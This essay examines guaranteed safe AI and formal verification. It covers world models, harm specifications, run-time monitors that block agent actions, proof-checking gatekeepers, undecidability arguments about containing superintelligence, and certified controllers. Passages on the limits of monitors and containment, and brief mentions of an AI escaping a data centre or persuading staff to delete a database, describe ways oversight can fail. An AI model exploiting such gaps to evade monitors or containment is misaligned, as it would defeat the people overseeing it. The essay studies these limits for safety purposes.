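They want these proofs to cover hardware as well as software, because attackers can bypass verified software by physical means. On some memory chips, for example, a program that repeatedly reads one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The chips they propose would erase their secret keys if anyone opened them.

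Tegmark and Omohundro are also among Dalrymple's co-authors on the 2024 paper, and critics often treat the two papers as one, but the 2024 paper is more guarded. It argues that guarantees of this kind are necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. But it also recommends combining methods, including ordinary testing, and predicts that partial successes will be useful even if the most ambitious projects fail. An objection may refute the claim that proofs would stop every stage of a terrorist attack without weakening the claim that a proof can limit the risk from one machine in one setting.

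### How far behind should a car stay?

A rule for self-driving cars has, on a small scale, all three parts of a guaranteed safe system. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye published it in 2017 as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car goes on accelerating for its whole reaction time and then brakes only gently. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ the rear car's reaction time. Let a be the most that the rear car accelerates during that time, b_min the least that it brakes afterwards, and b_max the most that the front car brakes. Before it stops, the rear car travels at most

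v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min),

and the front car travels at least v_f² / (2·b_max). The safe distance is the first quantity minus the second, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.4 metres while reacting and 124.0 while braking, and the front car covers 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is about 83 metres. The rear car is never the slower of the two in this case, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The cars therefore never touch if there is still a gap at that point.

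The world model here is the equations of motion plus the limits on acceleration and braking. The specification is that the cars don't collide, and a few lines of algebra are enough to verify this. The proof covers every way the front driver might brake, up to 8 m/s², without estimating how likely each one is.

If the road is icy and the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², the safe distance becomes about 207 metres. A car still following at 83 metres would hit the stopped car in front at about 22 m/s, or 80 km/h. The theorem still holds, because it covers only cars that brake at 4 m/s² or more, but a prediction based on it that this car would not hit the one in front would be wrong. The prediction can also fail if the front car runs into a stationary lorry, because it then stops far faster than its brakes could stop it, and a rear car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 139 metres.

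Engineers could assume braking of 2 m/s² all year round. The car would then stay almost seven seconds behind the one in front on a dry road in summer, and other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. More cautious assumptions make the prediction more reliable but the car less useful, so carmakers have a reason to choose less cautious ones.

### What the model leaves out

Predicting whether an AI system will cause a harm requires a world model that covers everything relevant to that harm. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody will soon have such a model for the threats people fear most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and biology has no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from.

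Dickson's example from engineering is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail through faults of its own. This was no proof that the lander would reach the ground in one piece, or even that a broken transistor would not stop the computer. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis puts software behind roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%. (The average goes back to the 1960s, and recent missions have done better.)

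Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that showing a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body's initial state. By 2024, a project at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on the state of human cells. They suggest inferring that state from data and allowing cautiously for error, but this is still a direction for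 research.

Dickson's argument against proving an arbitrary molecule harmless is convincing. The 2024 paper does include that goal, describing a hypothetical AI that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. But the paper also suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That proof needs only a list of sequences and a model of the machine, with no simulated bodies. It supports a much narrower prediction, because the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

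In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds finds substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. He objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the hard part of the problem into the world model without solving it. Even people who work on formal methods for AI safety accept part of this. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* grants that proofs about software give no assurance about the step from the specification to the world.

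Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to both critics in 2025 that a world model only has to be cautious enough for the particular claim being proved, not perfect. The rule about following distance supports this. It covers every driver in front without any psychology, because brakes and tyres limit how suddenly a car can slow down. Nothing comparable limits what a reader may do with a chatbot's answer, so a model that allowed for every possibility would forbid almost every reply.

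Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, rightly, that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least sets these out where regulators and the public can challenge them. seL4's developers defend their list of assumptions in much the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues further argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must itself predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less persuasive, because a proof of safety has to cover every route to harm, not just the one that such an AI would need to predict.

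In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, which people cross every day. To predict that a bridge will stand, engineers calculate with an imperfect model and add a margin. But their models improved partly because bridges collapsed. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind much weaker than it was designed to withstand. The engineers had treated wind as a steady push and left out the twisting it could set off. People trust bridges because of this long experience as well as the calculations, and there is no such record for machines that check whether molecules are safe.

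Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had already put the environment first among five challenges for verifying AI. Engineers verifying a device driver know exactly how the rest of the computer can interact with it, but with a self-driving car they may be unable even to list the variables that matter. Seshia and colleagues suggest computing which assumptions about the environment are enough to make the system safe, then checking those assumptions while the system runs. For the following car, the assumptions would form a short list that includes "the brakes can deliver 4 m/s²". They could still be false, but engineers would know what to measure.

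### Writing down harm

The specification has to rule out the harm that people care about. It is easy to specify that cars do not collide. Dalrymple and colleagues give the harder example of a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, since whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything in the reader's life. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Dickson adds the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

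Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm mathematically. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2022 that, roughly, an action harms somebody if it causes an outcome worse for them than some default. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, mentions a version with probabilities, which limits the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing:

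Pr(H | a) − Pr(H | do nothing) ≤ e.

The difficulty is then choosing the default. Suppose an AI controls a power grid and a large power station fails. If the AI does nothing, there is a 90% chance of a blackout. If doing nothing is the default, an action with a 60% chance of a blackout easily meets the specification, even if another action would have reduced the chance to 1%. Using what a skilled engineer would have done as the default makes the specification much better, but requires somebody to model the engineer's decisions.

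A simpler substitute for harm may work well until a capable system optimises against it. A hospital, for example, can reduce deaths on its wards by treating patients better or by sending dying patients home. Because of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, a specification for a strong planner has to be more accurate than one for a weak system. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, unlike the open-ended scores that AI developers often use in training. If a specification limits a car's chance of a collision, the car gains nothing by finding ever stranger ways to lower that chance once it is below the limit.

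Seshia has argued that specifications are sometimes easier to write for the whole system. Nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, but the requirement that a car not hit anyone can be stated without such a definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out, however, that a car surrounded by traffic can't avoid every possible collision, so they required only that their car never cause one. This rule is sensible for engineers and insurers, but it only helps predict who will be to blame for a crash, and passengers may care more about whether a crash will happen.

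The narrowest specifications do not mention harm. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area or stop after a set time. Each of these could make a disaster less likely, but the proof does not show by how much.

### Zero failures or very few?

Dickson writes that supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. This is wrong about the 2024 paper, which asks for a limit on the probability of failure and treats zero as a special case. The paper also states that any such limit is relative to the world model, and gives a formula for cases where the model may be wrong. Dickson's complaint fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since the infrastructure they describe stops an attack at every stage, which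 leaves little room for failure.

Dickson anticipates this reply. He would find supporters' claims more reasonable, but much less interesting, if they wanted only rough estimates of failure rates. In his view, a guarantee that a DNA synthesiser will never make a dangerous pathogen is worth much more than an estimate that it will do so 1% of the time. But this comparison leaves out failure rates between zero and 1%, and a well-founded limit of one in a billion would be nearly as good as zero for most purposes.

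A proof that the risk is below one in a billion supports that figure only if people are almost as sure of the world model, because Pr(H) ≤ e + Pr(not A). Dalrymple and colleagues propose to include doubt about the model in the calculation by using several models, much as Ord and colleagues allowed for the chance that a report was flawed. The resulting figure accounts for that doubt, but only across the models that somebody thought of including. The engineers who built the early-warning system at Thule could not have included a model with the moon in it, because they had not thought of the moon. Dickson aims his objection at a claim that Dalrymple and colleagues don't make, but this weaker form of it still holds.

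He also predicted that advances in AI would not help much with formal verification until it was too late. That prediction has not held for the proving itself. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used AI to prove properties of compiled software that experts would once have needed years to prove. There is less evidence about the other parts of his argument. An AI can write a world model in minutes, but somebody still has to check whether it is accurate, and for a virus or an economy that takes measurements and time.

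Evidence on AI agents, which act through software tools, fits this pattern. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying what agents plan and do, and treats specification as a bottleneck for the same reason Tolmach and Klaus do. No approach in the review was sound, complete and scalable while also tying its formal terms to the right things in the world and leaving the agent able to do its job.

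### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A run-time monitor can help detect when the assumptions fail by checking whether observations are consistent with the world model. If they are not, a backup takes over. The backup has to suit the situation, since switching off the controller of a car on a motorway would be unsafe. It also needs its own guarantee, with weaker assumptions than the main system's.

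In the icy road example, the car is 83 metres behind at 30 m/s when a sensor detects ice, so the monitor lowers the braking rate in the formula from 4 m/s² to 2. The safe distance rises to 207 metres, and the car is already much too close. If it brakes at once at 2 m/s² while the car in front keeps going at 30 m/s, the gap grows and the safe distance shrinks. After about 3.8 seconds the two are equal and the guarantee applies again. If the front car brakes hard during those 3.8 seconds, the cars may still crash even though the monitor worked perfectly. An engineer who wants a guarantee throughout has to make another assumption about the weather, which is that the monitor will give enough warning of ice.

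A monitor could at least detect the ice, but it would have to rely on indirect signs such as the temperature of the road or slight slipping of the wheels, because a car's braking grip can be measured mainly by braking. Other assumptions can fail without any early signs. If a drug causes cancer after ten years, a monitor in the factory cannot detect it.

Time makes this worse. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for it. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps in the real world with probability at least

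(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability is 92% after a day and about two in 100 trillion after a year. The system might well be safe for the whole year, since an error in the model doesn't necessarily cause harm, but the proof no longer supports that prediction. One remedy in the 2024 paper is to approve a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again.

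Monitoring is nevertheless the part of the proposal that works best today. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, it is the only approach to verifying agents that anyone has shown working in production. Its guarantees cover one or a few steps ahead, and blocking bad steps does not always lead to a good result. In one study of agents handling customers' transactions, a monitor intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. This can happen if, for example, an agent cancels a customer's flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, which leaves the customer without a flight even though every action that went through was permitted.

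### Who would install a gatekeeper?

This approach doesn't protect anyone from a system that runs without a gatekeeper. Developers lose time and money if they wait for proofs, and a competitor who doesn't wait gets ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of that time and money is spent only once. After people have written a good specification and built the tools, verifying the next AI system should take much less of both. They also compare proof certificates to the inspections behind nuclear treaties, because rival countries could check a certificate without trusting each other.

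Ammann is more cautious about that last point. A certificate is useful only to people who have good reason to think it belongs to the system they are dealing with. Checking the proof does not establish this, so somebody also has to confirm what is running in the data centre.

Omohundro, in his comment on Dickson's essay, expects replacing current technology with provably safe versions to be very hard, possibly with "great hardship and loss of life". He still thinks it is the right course, because he expects the attackers of the next decade to be much more powerful and AI to be much better at mathematics. He also thinks engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, rather than try to verify whatever they have already built. This also answers some general objections about programs that nobody can analyse.

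The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started the programme, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

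In November 2025, ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. It cancelled the selection and put its effort into the tools that AI systems would use to write models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive without ARIA's money. He had also already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough.

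Ammann's plan of May 2026 gives two reasons for the new direction. The first is the speed of AI progress, which led the programme to move £18 million from training AI models to building tools. The second is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. The second reason is a concession on the last premise of the argument, from people who had every reason to hope it would hold. But the programme gave up on getting everyone to use gatekeepers in time before anyone had shown whether they work for a powerful AI in an open-ended setting, so the decision is not evidence that they would fail technically.

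Its applications now start with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now often send their signals over the internet, where attackers can reach them. His reasons for working on software first were that results come faster there and that people will need good tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves. Software can also be modelled much more accurately than a human body. A firewall's decisions are outputs of a program, and proofs about such outputs have a good record. For example, attackers failed to break out of the helicopter's camera system.

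Ammann's plan still includes work on the physical world, such as balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. The programme's theorists are working on a common language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. According to the plan, if this succeeds, the risk will shift as AI takes over the proving. Trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then understand and audit. The programme is therefore funding tools that draw attention to hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It is also funding research into how the people affected should decide what level of risk is acceptable, which a proof cannot determine. Both projects run until the end of 2027.

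Other experts have addressed similarly limited questions. In June 2026, Irving, Sarma and colleagues published a survey of formal-methods experts for the research organisation RAND. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the servers and software that AI runs on, rather than what AI will do to the world. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and recommends it for the systems used to train, study and deploy AI. It predicts that proofs will secure a large share of the vulnerable components but won't remove every risk.

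*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* defends the same choice by using a comparison common among security experts, who often liken layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. A verified component may be a slice without holes, but attackers can still go through the holes in the other slices. Such a component supports a firm prediction about one route of attack. Predicting that an AI system will not escape from a data centre would also require knowledge of the locks, the staff and the unverified software.

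## What undecidability rules out

Dickson doubts proofs about AI's effects because people know too little about bodies and societies. Some writers argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe even in principle, because theorems limit what one program can compute about another. This objection would apply even if people knew everything about bodies and societies.

### A checker that cannot exist

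The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. A solution has to be a program that always finishes and is always right. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no such program exists.

Suppose a program called Halts could always determine correctly whether any given program would stop on any given input. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong.

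Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. His theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

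Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody can reliably contain an AI far more intelligent than people. They suppose there is a checker that can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. To find out whether a program T stops on input I, they write a new program with two steps.

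1. Run T on I in isolation, so that this step cannot hurt anyone.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

### Unpredictable and irreducible systems

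The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that proofs, software and intelligent agents cannot be fully verified. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, credits him with the term "unverifiability" for this limit. One of Yampolskiy's reasons is that a verifier may itself be wrong, so it needs another verifier, and so on. He also argues that people cannot predict exactly what a much more intelligent system will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent.

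The regress of verifying each verifier is the problem of the trusted base again. A small proof checker reduces that problem but cannot remove it. The argument about intelligence concerns predicting a system's exact actions, but a proof that a program cannot change a certain file doesn't require predicting what else the program will do.

Stephen Wolfram argues that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the result is to work through every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the colour its left neighbour had if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks random, and Wolfram conjectured that nobody can find a distant cell's colour much faster than by running the rule.

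A process can be irreducible in its details and still have simple properties that are easy to prove. In Rule 30, for example, black can spread by at most one cell per step, so after a million steps every cell more than a million places from the initial black cell is white.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show "undecidable and irreducible behavior". But a system that can run any program can also run predictable ones, and its designers have some control over which programs it runs.

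### Every program and one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made the main objection within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorems rule out a method that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. The properties that people have proved about seL4 and CompCert are all of the kind that Rice's theorem covers.

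Some individual programs cannot be proved harmless even if they are. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and does harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

A program can be extremely hard to analyse without anyone intending it, even if, as CSER argues, writing one that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, which are Turing machines (very simple abstract computers) that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, given a fixed number of internal states. The best five-state machine, found in 1989, has instructions that fit on a single line, yet it runs for 47,176,870 steps. To show that no other beats it, people had to settle whether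 each of its rivals ever stops, and about 40 were unresolved when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote. An online collaboration finished this work in 2024, 35 years after the machine was found, with a computer-checked proof.

The theorems also permit a verifier that makes only one kind of mistake. No verifier that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for all programs, but a sound one can exist if it rejects some safe programs. The gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI works this way, since it blocks any action without a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people must accept some positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. They don't mention that every error could be a false alarm, which makes the machine less useful but not more dangerous. Their definition of containment excludes this solution because it requires the control strategy to allow every harmless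 action.

### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory and time. A neural network of fixed size always finishes, and if its input has L bits, there are only 2^L inputs to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues therefore call the problem decidable but intractable for such networks (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). For a language model that reads 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible prompts has about half a million digits.

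An opinion piece in Scientific American calls AI alignment "a fool's errand" because of this sort of scale. Scale rules out checking inputs one at a time, but the proof about binary search covers every sorted list up to the size limit without examining any of them. The NP-completeness of verifying networks concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that verifying a particular network is infeasible.

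Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could in principle verify any one finite system, although the hardest cases would take an impossible amount of computation. But he argues that an AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might come to have. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about all statements, so an argument from it has the same gap as the argument from Rice's theorem. People often prove a particular statement for structures of every size, such as the invariant in binary search, which holds for arrays of any length. The theorem doesn't show that a particular AI design lacks a proof of this kind.

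### Designing for proof

Engineers can avoid having to verify arbitrary software by designing their systems to be verifiable, as Omohundro advises. Linux already does this on a small scale. It lets users load small programs into its kernel, but only after a checker has confirmed that they will finish and will not misuse memory. Until 2019 the checker rejected every program with a loop. This was somewhat inconvenient for programmers, since most loops are harmless, but it meant the checker never had to solve the halting problem.

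Melo and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which developers start with components proved to have a desired property and combine them only in ways proved to preserve it. This allows an unlimited number of provable systems, although it doesn't cover most possible systems. One of their designs adds a judge, a program that decides whether the model's output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default. The guarantee then holds for any model that is certain to halt, even if nobody understands how the model works. Someone still has to write a judge that recognises harmful outputs, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main practical difficulty.

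They also want AI systems to halt by design. One proposal is to give an agent the utility

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This guarantees that the agent stops only if somebody can prove that it really maximises U, which nobody can do for a trained network. Their other suggestion, a counter that cuts the system off after a fixed number of steps, needs no such proof.

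Halting is not enough to make safety decidable. Suppose a program accepts a number n, runs another program T on input I for n steps, and prints something harmful if T has stopped by then. The first program always halts, but some n leads to the harmful message only if T eventually stops, so deciding whether the program is safe for every n would require solving the halting problem. Developers therefore also have to limit the size of the input. Melo and colleagues do this in their neural network example, and add that a system that halts can still be misaligned.

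### Proving each answer

Instead of verifying a model, a user can demand a proof of each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to do this through an interactive proof, in which a simple, trusted verifier may question the model before accepting or rejecting its answer. The verifier V has to be sound in the following sense. For every input x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover,

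Pr(V accepts y as the answer to x) ≤ s,

where s is a small number fixed in advance. This holds even if the prover knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power.

In one experiment, a small transformer had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier's soundness error s is zero here because no pair can make a wrong answer pass.

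The best model answered 98.6% of the test questions correctly and proved its answers to 96.0% of them. An ordinary model answered 99.8% correctly but produced no proofs. When the training examples left out the intermediate steps of the calculation, the share of proved answers fell to 60.3%.

Distribution shift weakens this kind of guarantee much less than it weakens a statistical one. If users start asking unusual questions, the model may fail to prove more of its answers, but the answers the verifier accepts are as reliable as before. The method also works for some very hard problems, since interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input's length. The verifier's work stays manageable, although the prover's may not. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) continues this research with "doubly-efficient" proofs, which also limit the prover's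 work.

So far, Amit and colleagues' method requires a separately trained model for each task. It also requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which rules out most of what people ask chatbots.

### Agents that run code

The theorems apply more directly to AI agents than to language models alone. A language model produces each token in a fixed number of steps, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and Melo and colleagues point out that this loop may never end. Agents also write and run programs. When Alfonseca and colleagues assumed in 2021 that an AI could run any program, CSER replied that engineers could build an AI without that ability. That is still possible, but coding agents that run whatever they write are now in everyday use.

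Suppose someone tells an agent to run a script and delete a database when the script finishes. Whether the agent deletes the database depends on whether the script stops, so this ordinary office task has the same structure as the two-step program in the proof. A time limit on the script makes the question decidable, though running the script may be the only way to answer it.

It is usually better to restrict what the agent can do than to predict what it will do. seL4's integrity theorem holds for any program that runs on the kernel, including programs that nobody has analysed. If an agent has no permission to change the database, a proof of this kind guarantees that it can't, whether or not the script stops. The proof doesn't rule out harm through permitted actions, such as sending an email that persuades an employee to delete the database.

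When an AI system uses outside tools, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. Proving that this can't happen would require an accurate model of the server, which usually nobody has. This is the same lack of knowledge that Dickson describes in biology, and it would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

### What a forecaster should change

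Undecidability rules out a tool that correctly reports, for every AI system, whether it is safe, and better AI will not change that. But undecidability does not weaken an existing proof, because neither term on the right-hand side of Pr(H) ≤ e + Pr(not A) depends on whether safety is decidable for other programs.

The undecidability theorems give a reason to doubt that anyone will ever prove the safety of a powerful agent that wasn't designed for verification. They should lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a proof only slightly, because the attempt would probably fail first for lack of computing power, a specification and a world model. The estimate should depend much more on what developers choose to build, since a proof is far more likely for an agent with narrow permissions and a fixed time limit than for one that can run any code with access to everything.

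The lack of a safety proof is also poor evidence that a system will do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day, confident that it won't. That confidence comes from long experience with phones, and they say it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

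## Predicting a path and bounding it

People can know a system's rules perfectly and still be unable to predict it for long. But they may be able to prove limits on what it can do, as Rule 30 shows. Bounding a system's trajectory means proving that it will never leave some region. This can be far easier than predicting where the system will be at each moment, and it is often all that safety requires.

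### How fast a small error grows

A system is sensitive to initial conditions if two copies that start almost identically soon end up far apart. In a chaotic system, the gap between them grows exponentially at first. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) gives the relationship as

|x_t − x′_t| ≈ e^(λt) · |x_0 − x′_0|,

where x_t and x′_t are the states of the two copies at time t. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth. If λ is negative, the copies converge and errors fade away. If λ is positive, an initial error d grows to the largest tolerable error D when e^(λt) · d = D. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

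t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(D/d).

A forecast's horizon is longer when the initial error is smaller or, as *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) points out, when the system is less chaotic. Weather forecasters cannot make the weather less chaotic, so they have to reduce the error, which gains time slowly because the horizon grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks.

The logistic map is a standard example. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), so 0.3 becomes 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so a small error doubles at each step on average. Suppose someone knows the starting number to within 10⁻¹⁰ and can tolerate an error of 0.1. The error can grow a billionfold before it reaches that limit, which takes about 30 doublings, so the horizon is about 30 steps. Knowing the starting number a million times more precisely, to within 10⁻¹⁶, adds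 only about 20 steps. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic has a rounding error of roughly 10⁻¹⁶, so a computed path strays far from the true one after about 50 steps even if it starts from exactly the right number.

It is still easy to prove that x always stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there. The next value, 4x(1 − x), equals 1 − (2x − 1)². If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so its square is between 0 and 1, and so is the next value. The long-run frequencies of x are predictable too. From almost any starting point, x is below 0.1 about 20% of the time. An insurer who pays out whenever x is below 0.1 could therefore set a sensible premium, even though an approximate starting value isn't enough to predict x at step 1,000.

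### Proofs that hold for ever

The statement "x is between 0 and 1" is an invariant, like the one in the proof of binary search. People can rarely find an invariant just by looking at a system's formula, so engineers search for a function V that assigns a number to every state and prove how that number changes as the system moves.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the system gets there. Energy plays a similar role for a pendulum with friction. Since friction only removes energy, we know without calculating the pendulum's motion that if it is released from rest at 30 degrees, it never swings beyond 30 degrees. Likewise, if V starts at 5 and never rises, the system can't reach any state where V is 6.

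A barrier certificate, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in 2004, is a function that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, together with a proof that once the function is at or below zero, it stays there as the system runs. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, even if it never settles.

These methods turn a claim about the whole future into a claim about one step from each state, which a computer can often check. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function. A solver then either proved that the network met the conditions throughout a region or found a state where it failed. When the solver found a failure, the researchers added that state to the training data and tried again.

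Random disturbances such as gusts of wind can make V rise whatever the controller does, so a supermartingale certificate only requires V to fall on average. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), V is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least β at every unsafe state. The expected value of V must fall by at least some fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its target or V reaches β. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 1/β, the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state.

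This follows from a result called Ville's inequality, which says that

Pr(V ever reaches β) ≤ V₀ / β,

where V₀ is the starting value. Think of a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt and plays only games that do not favour him. Suppose he stops if he ever has £20, and let q be the chance that he gets there. His average wealth is then at least 20q. But no sequence of such games can raise his average wealth above £1, so q is at most 1/20. In the same way, if V starts at 1 and every unsafe state has a V of at least 20, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%.

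This bound does not depend on the number of steps, so a supermartingale certificate for 95% still holds after a million years, provided that the equations still describe the system. Žikelić and colleagues certified neural controllers for three small simulated tasks, with probabilities of 90.4% for avoiding obstacles, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system.

### A certified controller for a chaotic system

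In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) did this for the Lorenz system, which is chaotic when left alone. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised its three equations as a simple model of rising warm air. Kong and colleagues added random noise and trained a neural controller to steer the system to a target region while avoiding unsafe states.

The controller and the certificate were trained together. The training program divides the space of possible states into cells and uses interval bounds, like those in neural network verifiers, to find how badly each cell could violate the certificate's conditions. Training continues until the total violation is zero, which means the conditions hold everywhere in the space. For the Lorenz system, this took about four hours and 68,502 cells, and it proved that the controller succeeds with probability at least 95% from every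 permitted starting state.

Kong and colleagues did the same for a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward. The aircraft had to get from near-hover to forward flight safely in turbulent conditions. This problem also had three state variables and a 95% guarantee, but solving it took almost 23 hours. Every simulated run succeeded on both tasks, but the simulations used the same equations as the proofs, so they don't test whether a real XV-15 would behave like the model.

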